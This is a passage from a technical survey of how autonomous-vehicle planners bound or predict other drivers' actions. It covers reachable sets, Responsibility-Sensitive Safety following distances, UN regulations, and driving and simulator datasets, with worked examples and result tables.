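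Testing can also miss rare failures. A car that causes one fatal accident per million hours has a 37% chance of driving a million hours without any. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer than people. They calculate that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's roughly 100 million driverless miles are about 0.3% of that distance.

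Setting a bound on a driver's actions takes less evidence than predicting them. Nobody can be sure whether the driver ahead will brake in the next two seconds, but tyres on dry asphalt rarely slow an ordinary car by much more than 10 m/s², whatever the driver intends.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state a vehicle could be in at a given time if it starts within a known range of states and its inputs stay within known limits. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) uses this definition with the bicycle model.

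Suppose a planner wants the reachable set of a car travelling at 20 m/s. It starts with the car's measured position and speed, and widens both by the measurement error. It then sets limits on the driver's inputs, for example braking of up to 8 m/s², acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and steering that accelerates the car sideways by up to 4 m/s². Next, it uses the vehicle model to find how far the car can get under those limits. On a straight road, full braking gives the shortest distance and full acceleration the longest:

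$$x_{\min} = vt - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8\,t^2, \qquad x_{\max} = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\,t^2$$

The first formula holds until the car stops, after 2.5 seconds. Leaving out measurement error, and treating sideways motion separately as ½ × 4 × t², gives these figures:

| Time ahead | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Difference | Sideways, to either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9 m | 10.25 m | 1.25 m | 0.5 m |
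| 1 s | 16 m | 21 m | 5 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 44 m | 20 m | 8 m |
| 3 s | 25 m | 69 m | 44 m | 18 m |

Finally, the planner adds the car's length and width and looks for a path of its own that stays out of the resulting area at every moment. It repeats the whole calculation, which requires no probabilities, when new measurements arrive.

The disadvantage is that the set grows quickly. After two seconds, it covers 20 m of road and more than one lane on either side. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, describe a commercial system, Volvo's City Safety, that avoids this problem by predicting only half a second ahead. It calculates where its own car could be within that time and checks whether a detected object lies in that area. This works in city driving below 35 mph, but at higher speeds the set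 becomes so large that the system would intervene far too often.

Traffic rules can shrink the set of positions that other cars could occupy. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how a planner computes the full set and then removes the parts that other cars could reach only by breaking a rule, such as a ban on overtaking. The smaller set leaves the automated car more room, but it is valid only for drivers who obey the rule. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model helps choose manoeuvres, uses forecasts of the most likely trajectories to interact with other drivers and sets of this kind to check safety. Its guarantee likewise covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules.

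Another way to save effort is to compute less of the set. A planner may only need to know how far another vehicle could move towards it, which is

$$\rho(d) = \max_{x \in S}\; d \cdot x$$

where S is the reachable set and d is an arrow of length one pointing from the other vehicle to the automated one. Das and Ornik tested this on a simulated small-scale vehicle whose exact dynamics the planner didn't know. Computing the full set 1.65 seconds ahead took 0.457 seconds. Their method picks a single vehicle model that reaches nearly as far as any other in the chosen direction, and took 0.154 seconds. Since their planner replans about every 0.4 seconds, only the faster method finishes in time.

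The faster method's set fell up to 4.8% short of the full set in the directions Das and Ornik reported. A safety method should err towards too large a set. However, the full set was itself an overestimate, so the real shortfall may be smaller. The assumed inputs matter more than this shortfall. Das and Ornik let the other vehicle's acceleration vary by only 0.48 m/s² from its current estimated value, although they allowed the vehicle up to 1.4 m/s² overall. A driver who suddenly brakes hard would leave the computed set.

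### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, built Responsibility-Sensitive Safety around the limits that a reasonable driver may assume. They start from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and turn it into formulas. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

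$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car begins braking after a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a_max,accel. It then brakes at a_min,brake or harder. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than a_max,brake. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

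The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, if it is accelerating. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the automated car is behind. It responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s². If the driver ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe gap is

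$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

Only the assumption about the driver ahead varies in the table. The last column shows how many cars could pass in an hour if each were 5 m long and kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the driver ahead | Safe gap | Time to cover the gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 0.8 s | 3,530 |
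| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 s | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 s | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 s | 1,020 |

If the driver ahead were certain never to brake harder than 4 m/s², a planner could follow 25 m closer than if it had to allow for 8 m/s², and the lane could carry more than twice as many cars. A learned driver model that gives a 99% probability of gentle braking doesn't establish that limit or justify the shorter gap, because the remaining 1% still includes hard braking.

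Underestimating how hard the driver ahead may brake can cause a collision. If the automated car follows at 15.4 m and brakes at 4 m/s² as planned while the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after 2.2 seconds at a closing speed of about 12 m/s (42 km/h). To avoid the collision, the automated car would have to brake at 7.3 m/s². It could instead plan from the start to brake harder. Planned braking of 6 m/s² reduces the safe gap behind a driver who may brake at 8 m/s² to 22 m, but it gives the driver behind the automated car less time to react.

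The rear car can keep a safe gap without constantly calculating what might follow. Whenever the gap becomes too short, it has to give what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. During the response time, any action is allowed except accelerating beyond the limit. The car must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap was safe just before it became too short, this response prevents a rear-end collision. The same reasoning applies each time, so a car that always responds properly never hits the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold.

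*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion, to confirm this reasoning for movement along the road. The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it can't establish that real drivers brake no harder than 8 m/s².

The method also requires little computation. A planner can work out the proper response to each nearby car separately and then obey the strictest limit on its own acceleration. The computation therefore grows linearly with the number of cars, not exponentially as in a feedback game.

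### Bounds learned from recorded drivers

Physical limits on a driver's inputs lead to very large sets, and reasonable limits are open to dispute. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues tried to learn the limits from how people drive. They recorded about 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a driving simulator, on a two-lane, one-way road with up to three other vehicles.

Their method moves all the recorded paths to the same starting point and searches for the smallest area that contains a chosen share of them. If the share is 90%, an optimisation program leaves out the tenth of the paths whose removal shrinks the area most. The result is an empirical reachable set. They made one set for keeping lane and another for changing lane, because a single set for both would have to cover everything in between. They used the drivers' turn signals to label the recordings, and trained a classifier to identify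 which set applies from the surrounding traffic.

They then checked how many new paths stayed inside the sets and compared each set's area with that of a general reachable set based on the car's speed.

| Set | New paths inside | Area saved compared with the general set |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, all recorded paths | 98% | 64% |
| Lane keeping, 90% of recorded paths | 72% | 72% |
| Lane changing, all recorded paths | 84% | 11% |
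| Lane changing, 90% of recorded paths | 68% | 43% |

For lane keeping, the full set was much smaller than the general set and missed few paths. For lane changing, it was almost as large as the general set and still missed 16% of new paths. In both cases, sets that left out a tenth of the recordings missed far more than a tenth of the new paths. Some of the misses may come from choosing the wrong set, since the researchers warn that the method depends heavily on recognising the driver's mode.

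Any method that takes its limits from recordings will miss some actions. If drivers' hardest braking in 100 recordings sets the limit, and the next recording comes from the same kind of driving, it has about a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. Reducing that chance to one in a million takes about a million recordings. Supporters of this view prefer bounds to forecasts because data on rare actions are scarce, but learned bounds have the same problem. They are more useful for reducing a planner's excessive caution than for guaranteeing its safety. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) uses them for that purpose with pedestrians, for whom researchers have no agreed model of motion. It builds each pedestrian's reachable set only from past tracks of people who were behaving in the same way.

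### Adding a worst case to the forecast

A planner can also combine forecasts of ordinary driving with a worst-case scenario. In *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Zeinali and Schildbach (2023) do this on a three-lane highway. Their filter gives each nearby driver six possible intentions, each pairing one of three target lanes with either holding a speed or keeping a distance. Two nearby vehicles therefore produce 36 scenarios. The planner drops the improbable ones and adds one in which the vehicle ahead brakes continuously.

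At each step, the planner computes two sequences of inputs. One follows the preferred route with comfortable gaps in the likely scenarios, and the other only has to avoid a collision in the worst case. Both must begin with the same input, which is the only one the car carries out before replanning. The car can therefore drive normally as long as its next move leaves it able to stop in time.

The researchers prove that if such a pair of plans exists at the start, one will exist at every later step. The planner has to look far enough ahead for its own car to stop, which takes at least

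$$N_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{v}{a\,T_p} \right\rceil$$

steps, where v is the car's speed, a its hardest braking, T_p the length of a step, and the brackets round up to a whole number. With braking of 4 m/s² and steps of 0.4 seconds, a car at 34.8 m/s needs 22 steps and one at 25.07 m/s needs 16.

Those were the starting speeds in the two tests, which used traffic recorded on German highways. In the first, the automated car slowed behind another vehicle and changed lanes after 7.6 seconds. In the second, it slowed and stayed in its lane. It drove safely both times, but the planner planned only 15 steps ahead, so neither test met the condition for the guarantee at the start.

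The assumed worst case was also mild, with the vehicle ahead braking at 3 m/s². At the start of the second test, that vehicle was travelling at 23.21 m/s and its recorded position was less than 20 m ahead. If it had braked at 6 m/s², the automated car would have needed a gap of about 34 m, even if it braked immediately at its full 4 m/s². The likely scenarios can make such a planner less cautious in ordinary traffic, but its protection in an emergency still depends on the braking rate assumed for the vehicle ahead.

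### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed limits on braking and response time. These limits determine what every driver, human or automated, is entitled to expect from the others, so a manufacturer shouldn't choose them alone.

Standards and regulations have so far not required planners to allow for every input a driver may reasonably make. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users in common situations. For a car following another, these include how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. The standard leaves the values to those who build or regulate the cars.

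UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, is worded more broadly. Under the 2021 text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, an activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". That sentence sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable" or "preventable". The amendments a UN working party adopted in September 2026 concern other matters, namely safety management and the use of these systems in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle regulations.

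Newer rules cover automated driving in general. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

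The benchmark in these rules is a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the central principle as requiring systems to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as that driver. Manufacturers have to support their claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single numerical threshold. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

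Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a careful driver, without favouring any one approach. In the worked example, a manufacturer could therefore argue for either 6 or 8 m/s², and the choice would change its car's following distance by more than 8 m. This flexibility would let manufacturers adjust their assumptions to local roads and vehicles. The disadvantage is that two approved cars may be designed with different assumptions about the same human driver.

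### Merging in dense traffic

Critics object that a planner which allows for the worst case will never join a busy road. At 20 m/s, a merging car needs 40.4 m to the car ahead, and the driver behind needs the same distance if her response time and braking are the same. Adding 5 m for the merging car itself gives 85.8 m, or a gap of 4.3 seconds. If cars pass 1.5 seconds apart, no such gap appears. Even if everyone could trust the others to brake no harder than 4 m/s², the gap would have to be 1.8 seconds. These figures assume a response time of half a second, and people take longer than that, so the real distances would be greater.

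Allowing for everything a driver could physically do would be worse. A car in the next lane can move 2 m sideways within a second, so a planner that allowed for every possible swerve could never drive alongside another car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car with others on every side can do nothing to rule out a crash, and that it could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

Supporters of this view accept the criticism of full worst-case planning but say their own model differs. They explicitly reject the idea that a careful car must never make another driver change speed. Their rules allow a car to merge ahead of another driver who has enough room to respond by braking moderately. Proposed UN guidance is similar. A May 2026 revision listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would clarify that the ban on unreasonably disrupting traffic allows normal interaction, such as using on-ramps.

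This reply means the fourth view depends more on prediction than it first appears to. Assuming an upper limit on how hard the driver ahead will brake only rules out a harmful action. But to merge in front of a driver, the planner has to assume that driver will brake by at least a certain amount within a certain time, which is a modest prediction of her control input.

Edging forward to test the driver's response reduces this reliance, provided the automated car can still stop short of the other car's path. This is much easier in slow traffic. At 5 m/s, the safe distance in the example falls to 5.7 m, so the whole gap must be 16.4 m. With cars 1.5 seconds apart, a driver has to fall back about 9 m to create it, compared with 56 m at 20 m/s. A bounded planner can join a queue if a driver makes room, but on a fast, full road it may have to wait a long time.

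### When a driver breaks the assumptions

The other objection is that a guarantee doesn't help when a driver does what the planner assumed she wouldn't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, their proof no longer holds and an accident may follow. Raising that maximum makes such cases rarer but lengthens every following distance, and with no maximum the planner has to treat each car ahead as if it were already standing still.

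A broken assumption matters more the further the driver exceeds it. Suppose the automated car keeps the 40.4 m gap and the driver ahead brakes at 8.5 m/s² instead of 8. The automated car can still avoid a collision by braking at 4.1 m/s² instead of 4, which is well within its ability. The model requires it to do so, because a car must avoid an accident whenever it can without causing another. There is no such margin when a driver runs a red light or travels far above the speed limit, as one did in the 2022 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi.

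Supporters can reply that the guarantee is meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident, since no car can ensure that it will never be in one. Regulators have discussed a similar distinction. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would stop listing every collision as a failure to meet the UN rules, because some collisions are unavoidable or caused by other road users. The distinction assigns blame fairly, but a passenger can still be hurt in a crash that is entirely the other driver's fault.

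A planner can do better by checking whether its assumptions still fit its measurements. A driver 30 m from a red light at 20 m/s would have to brake at 6.7 m/s² to stop at the line. If she hasn't started to brake, the planner should stop relying on the rule that drivers obey red lights and add the junction to her reachable set. It would then have about a second and a half before she reaches it.

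## Can a driver's control inputs be known from outside? The datasets

A planner that wants to know whether a driver is going to run a red light has to find out whether she has started to brake. If it can't see her brake lights, it has to work out her acceleration from her car's positions. The simplest method uses three positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, measured at intervals of Δt:

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\Delta t^2}$$

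Every measured position is slightly wrong. If the errors are independent and typically of size σ, their squares add up, and the middle position contributes four times as much as each of the others because the formula doubles it. The total is 6σ², so the typical error in the acceleration is

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}$$

With a position error of 5 cm and ten readings a second, this gives the acceleration error of about 12 m/s² from the earlier braking example. Taking readings one second apart reduces the error to 0.12 m/s², but the estimate then takes longer to reflect a change in the driver's braking. The table is for a driver who starts to brake and keeps braking equally hard.

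| Time between readings | Typical error | Estimate reaches half the true braking after | Estimate reaches the true braking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 12 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.2 s | 3.1 m/s² | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.49 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| 1 s | 0.12 m/s² | 1 s | 2 s |

The delay mostly affects how well the planner can judge the strength of the braking, and has little effect on how soon it can detect it. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the estimate reaches twice its typical error after about 0.3 seconds, whether the readings are half a second or a full second apart. By then the car is about 25 cm behind where it would have been without braking. But the estimate from readings half a second apart is still only about 1 m/s², which would also fit a driver who has been braking gently for some time.

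These figures are pessimistic for some sensors. Tracking errors often persist from one reading to the next, and a constant 5 cm error cancels out. Radar measures relative speed directly, so the planner needs only one subtraction to estimate acceleration. If that speed is typically wrong by 0.1 m/s, two readings half a second apart give an acceleration error of about 0.3 m/s². An automated car with good radar can measure the acceleration of the car ahead fairly well, though still with some delay.

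Steering is hardest to recover at low speed, because the curvature of a path is the sideways acceleration divided by the speed squared. An error of 0.12 m/s² in sideways acceleration corresponds to an error of about 1.5 degrees in the Nissan Leaf's steering-wheel angle at 15 m/s, but about 13 degrees at 5 m/s. Knowing the steering would also be most useful at low speeds, because that is when drivers edge forward and negotiate.

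### What smoothing recovers and what it hides

Smoothing uses all the readings in a period instead of three. Fitting a parabola to the eleven readings from one second gives an acceleration error of 0.34 m/s², compared with 0.49 m/s² for three readings spread over the same second. Lengthening the period to two seconds helps much more, reducing the fitted parabola's error to 0.07 m/s².

People who prepare a dataset can also use readings taken after the moment they are estimating. In *INTERACTION Dataset*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) track vehicles in drone video with a Kalman filter, which predicts each vehicle's next position and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. They then apply a Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, which goes back through the recording and revises each estimate using later ones. In *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data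 through Flow Matching*, Zink, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) filter recordings from Volkswagen cars to remove variations faster than about two cycles a second. They run the filter both forwards and backwards so that the smoothed signal doesn't lag behind the real one.

A planner on the road has no later readings, so its estimates will be worse than those in the datasets. Smoothing can also make a prediction method look better than it is. If a dataset calculates acceleration from three position readings, each a second apart, and assigns it to the time of the middle one, then braking at 6 m/s² appears as 3 m/s² at the instant it begins and as 0.75 m/s² half a second earlier. A network given this data can appear to anticipate braking when it is only using information from later readings. A fair test would recalculate the accelerations from past readings alone.

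Smoothing also hides short inputs. Suppose a startled driver brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds. With readings a second apart, the estimated deceleration never exceeds 0.83 m/s² and is spread over more than two seconds, as if she had only lifted off the accelerator. This hardly affects a forecast of her position, since she has lost only 0.9 m/s of speed. But the timing and strength of her first pedal movement are lost, and these matter a lot for learning how drivers react to danger.

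### Many vehicles, but no pedals

The largest datasets contain vehicle positions. The INTERACTION dataset covers 11 locations in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, including roundabouts, merges and junctions without traffic lights. It has about 16.5 hours of video and 40,054 vehicles, with each vehicle's position given ten times a second. Zhan and colleagues chose to record busy places at rush hour, and counted 13,375 pairs of interacting vehicles, mostly pairs that would have reached the same point within three seconds of each other.

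Recording from above captures every vehicle that might have influenced a driver, whereas a car's own sensors can miss some, for example when a van hides the queue that made somebody brake. Zhan and colleagues also compare their data with highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They describe highD as larger and more accurate than the older NGSIM highway data, but say it contains very few near-collisions and little aggressive driving.

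Their own dataset includes several near-collisions and a slight collision, in which a driver leaving a stop sign turned right as another car, which had the right of way, turned right towards the same area. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the first driver may have expected the other car to go straight on and accelerated too early. The recording is also consistent with a driver who didn't look, or who saw the danger and braked too late. The first driver's pedal movements, which position data leave out, would help to distinguish these explanations.

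The Waymo Open Motion Dataset comes from sensors on Waymo's cars. *IAMCV Multi-Scenario Vehicle Interaction Dataset* (Certad, del Re and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or over 570 hours, with ten readings a second. Much of this is uneventful, and *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 53.6% of the vehicles in the dataset are stationary.

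Jiang and colleagues searched four datasets (Waymo's, INTERACTION, nuPlan and Lyft Level 5) for interactions. They extended each vehicle's path at its current speed and looked for pairs whose paths would cross within five seconds, with arrival times less than three seconds apart. They counted an interaction when the smallest total amount of braking and acceleration that would resolve the conflict was above a threshold. Only about 3% of the recorded scenes had an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% had one among three or more. The search still produced 65,399 interactions, 28,666 of them from Waymo's data. On average, an interaction lasted 1.1 seconds and required 1.8 m/s² of braking and acceleration in total.

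That figure is the acceleration the situation required, assuming that everyone would otherwise have held their speed. It is not a record of what drivers did with the pedals, and they may have braked earlier, later or harder. Where a source has no accelerations, InterHub's software calculates them from successive measurements, so these values have the same error problem. But the dataset labels interactions involving an automated vehicle, so it can help researchers compare how people move near automated and human-driven cars.

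InterHub also provides a harder test for position forecasters. Jiang and colleagues tested MTR, an influential 2022 forecaster, on Waymo's ordinary test scenes and on 1,000 of the most intense interactions. Its average error rose from 0.75 to 0.92 m, and the share of cases in which all its guesses missed rose from 19% to 36%. On Lyft's data, the average error of another forecaster, ContextVAE, rose from 0.24 to 0.59 m. Average scores on ordinary traffic therefore overstate how well a forecaster handles conflicts between drivers.

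### One car's pedals

An instrumented car can record its driver's inputs from its own electronics. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes 104 hours of driving in such a car around the San Francisco Bay Area for Honda's research institute. The car recorded throttle angle, brake pressure, steering angle, turning rate and speed a hundred times a second, while cameras and lidar recorded the surroundings. Annotators then labeled the driver's actions, such as turning left, and the reasons for stopping or swerving, such as a parked car.

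This lets us measure how much a driver's inputs reveal about the manoeuvre. Ramanishka and colleagues trained networks to recognise manoeuvres at each moment from present and past data. One network used the pedal positions, steering, speed and turning rate, another used video from the car, and a third used both. The scores below are average precision, where 100 is perfect and random guessing would score less than 7 on any of these manoeuvres.

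| Manoeuvre | Inputs and motion | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 74 | 54 | 77 |
| Left turn | 66 | 58 | 76 |
| Passing an intersection | 36 | 66 | 77 |
| Lane change to the left | 26 | 28 | 42 |
| Lane change to the right | 13 | 26 | 23 |
| Merge | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Turns are easy to recognise from the driver's inputs because they need large steering movements. Lane changes are hard to recognise, probably because a small movement of the wheel could equally be following a bend. The networks recognised few lane changes and almost no merges, even with exact readings that no outside observer could get. A better network would do better, especially as these used only three samples a second. Even so, the result makes it less likely that a planner could infer a driver's intention by measuring her inputs without also considering the road and the surrounding traffic, which provide much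 of the information.

In a check of ten drives, an outside annotator and an expert at Honda agreed on 98% of the labels. But the researchers did not measure agreement on when a manoeuvre starts and ends, which they call a subjective judgement, and the start time is the important part for a planner.

IAMCV, the dataset of Certad and colleagues, has about 15 hours of driving, mostly in Germany, on highways, country roads, city junctions and roundabouts. It records the accelerator's position on a scale from 0 to 1 and the steering wheel's angle and torque. For the brake, the paper lists only whether the driver is pressing the pedal, which is about as much as a brake light would show, so braking strength again has to be inferred from the car's motion. The researchers chose several places that others had already filmed with drones, so they can compare the driver's view with the view from above,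 though not for the same encounters.

The Volkswagen recordings cover far more people. More than 170 company drivers used about 30 cars in over 30 countries for two years. The cars had no adaptive cruise control or other driver assistance, so all the driving was manual. Zink and colleagues describe measurements of the car's speed and acceleration, and radar and camera measurements of the gap to the car ahead and its relative speed. They don't describe pedal or steering signals.

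Even a dataset of this size shrinks quickly when researchers need comparable situations. Zink and colleagues wanted to predict how a driver would approach a much slower car from how she approached a slightly slower one. From more than 16,000 recordings, they kept only approaches at 20 m/s or more to a car travelling at a nearly constant speed, and then only those by the six drivers with the most examples, which left 271 approaches. They summarised each approach with two numbers, which measured how strongly the driver responded to the gap and to the speed difference. The distribution of these numbers predicted by their method was about six times closer to the measured distribution than the one predicted by a simpler method that shifted everyone by the same amount. This partly supports the idea that habits carry over between situations, but all the approaches were routine, and a driver's habits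 when closing gradually on a lorry may be of little use in predicting how she brakes in an emergency.

### Staged emergencies

Researchers can create near-crashes on demand in a simulator without anyone getting hurt. *The COMMOTIONS Urban Interactions Driving Simulator Study Dataset* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes two emergencies staged for 80 people at the University of Leeds. In the first, a car waiting at a side road pulled out when the participant was three or four seconds away. In the second, an oncoming car slowed and flashed its headlights, which in Britain signals that a driver is giving way. The car then sped up when the participant began to turn across its path.

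Participants had already encountered a harmless version of each situation during the same drive, so they had some reason to trust the other car. Each participant faced each emergency only once, which gave 160 observations and limited how much participants could learn to expect emergencies. However, the other car followed a program, so it couldn't brake in response to the participant as a frightened human driver would.

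*DISC*, a dataset from a virtual-reality simulator, has more variety. It contains 1,207 drives by 107 people through twelve scenarios, including a car that cuts in without signalling, a driver who runs a red light and a deer crossing the road. The accompanying description shows how four people responded to the same sudden lane change. One steered past the other car, one left the road, one stopped and one accelerated past, so a single average response would not describe any of them.

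The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their driving style. In the deer scenario, people with a riskier style drove somewhat faster (a correlation of 0.23), but style had almost no correlation with acceleration. That might mean habits disappear in an emergency, or it might be an artefact of the method. The researchers added up each person's accelerations, and if they kept the signs, braking would have cancelled out speeding up.

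*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), has by far the most emergencies per driver. Twelve volunteers drove freely in a moving simulator that ran CARLA, an open-source driving simulation, and one withdrew with motion sickness. A program repeatedly picked the surrounding car that posed the greatest risk and made it brake suddenly or change lanes recklessly. This produced 1,879 usable emergencies in 22.5 hours, recorded at 20 readings a second. Volunteers crashed in 717 of the emergencies (38%). They steered without braking in 34%, braked without steering in 5%, and did both in the rest.

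Those shares may not hold on real roads. The program created an emergency about every 39 seconds, so volunteers had good reason to expect the next one. A driver who has just avoided five cars is likely to have her foot near the brake and to know which way she would swerve.

A simulator has to read the pedals and steering wheel to move the car, so it could record a driver's inputs without any of the measurement errors described above. Surprisingly, the published descriptions include little about these inputs. Wang and colleagues describe paths and maps and mention the steering angle only as part of a risk calculation, and *DISC* lists positions, speeds and eye movements but no pedal signals. Srinivasan and colleagues list the signals only in a file that comes with the data.

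### Predicting drivers in an emergency

Wang and colleagues used their emergency data to test ten existing prediction methods and a new one. They argue that methods trained on ordinary traffic sometimes predict "friendlier" driving than actually occurs, because the public datasets contain few dangerous moments.

The method modifies MTR in three ways. First, it calculates how much risk each nearby vehicle poses to the driver. It draws the arc the driver's car would follow at constant speed and steering, assigns a higher collision probability to anything close to that arc, and multiplies this probability by a severity based on the energy of the impact. The network receives the result alongside the usual motion and map data. Second, each candidate path combines one of 16 possible endpoints with one of three or four levels of risk, so the candidates always include dangerous futures. Third, the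 network predicts how the risk will develop as well as where the car will go.

The table shows the error at the end of the forecast for the volunteer's car. The researchers grouped the emergencies by how they ended. The constant-speed and constant-acceleration methods each make one forecast, while the two networks each make six and are scored on the best one.

| Method | No collision | Collision within 1 s | Collision within 2 s | Collision within 5 s |
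|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 5.4 m | 0.28 m | 4.1 m | 14.9 m |
| Constant acceleration | 9.5 m | 0.58 m | 7.2 m | 22.3 m |
| MTR, retrained on emergencies | 2.2 m | 0.22 m | 1.5 m | 5.2 m |
| Risk-aware version, three levels | 1.9 m | 0.18 m | 1.2 m | 4.6 m |

Predictions that assumed the driver would hold her present acceleration were worse in every group than predictions that ignored it. This is probably because drivers in an emergency keep changing what they do, not because of measurement error, since a simulator gives each car's exact motion. Someone who brakes hard for half a second and then swerves will be far from where steady braking would have taken her. Knowing a driver's present input therefore helps a planner only if the planner can also predict how long she will maintain it.

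In the last second before a crash, assuming constant speed worked almost as well as the networks, because the driver had too little time to change much. With more than a second to go, the networks were clearly better, though their six guesses exaggerate the advantage. When every method made a single guess, constant speed failed to predict 32% of the collisions, constant acceleration 44%, MTR 24% and the risk-aware version 20%.

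The risk-aware method also raised false alarms. A version with four risk levels gave an average crash probability, across its candidate paths, of 79% in cases that ended in a crash and 28% in cases that didn't. A planner that reacted strongly to a 28% risk would brake often, although some braking would have been sensible because all the cases were real emergencies.

The researchers illustrate the difficulty of emergencies by comparing MTR's final error of 5.2 m with 1.0 m on Waymo's ordinary traffic. The comparison is unfair because 5.2 m is the error for the hardest of the four groups, and the error in emergencies without a collision was 2.2 m. Eleven drivers are also too few to show how well any of these methods would predict the wider population.

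The test gives mixed evidence on whether it is better to forecast positions or predict inputs. The risk-aware method forecasts positions, and it reduced the average error by about 14% compared with the best existing method in each group. But its risk calculation uses the driver's steering angle as well as the car's position and speed. The simulator supplied that angle, while a planner on the road would have to estimate it from the curve of the car's path. The network also used a simple theory of what frightens drivers, so its success doesn't show that positions alone contain enough information.

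### One scene under thirteen actions

All the recordings so far contain only one future for each situation, so they can't show what would have happened after a different action. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) addresses this by running the same simulated scene thirteen times.

They first let an expert program with full access to the simulator's information drive a route in CARLA. They then found a moment just before it made a safety-relevant manoeuvre, such as avoiding a blocked lane, and replayed the route from the start with the same settings. At that moment, the car accelerated straight ahead, braked, steered left or steered right for 2.5 seconds, and then the expert took over again. Each action had three strengths, which makes twelve alternatives, and the expert's original choice is the thirteenth.

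Such a comparison is valid only if all thirteen versions start the same. Restarting a complex simulation can produce small differences in the surrounding traffic, so Khanzada and colleagues discarded scenes in which the replays differed too much. They also checked whether a program could predict the coming action from the seconds before it, and it was right at best 8.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for chance. They kept 606 of 2,467 scenes, losing most of the others because some actions were missing or the car had not carried them out exactly as specified.

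The researchers then trained a network to predict the automated car's path during the 2.5 seconds. Its average error was 4.9 m when given only the action, 4.2 m when given only the preceding events, and 2.2 m when given both. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the network was predicting the path of the same car that carried out the action.

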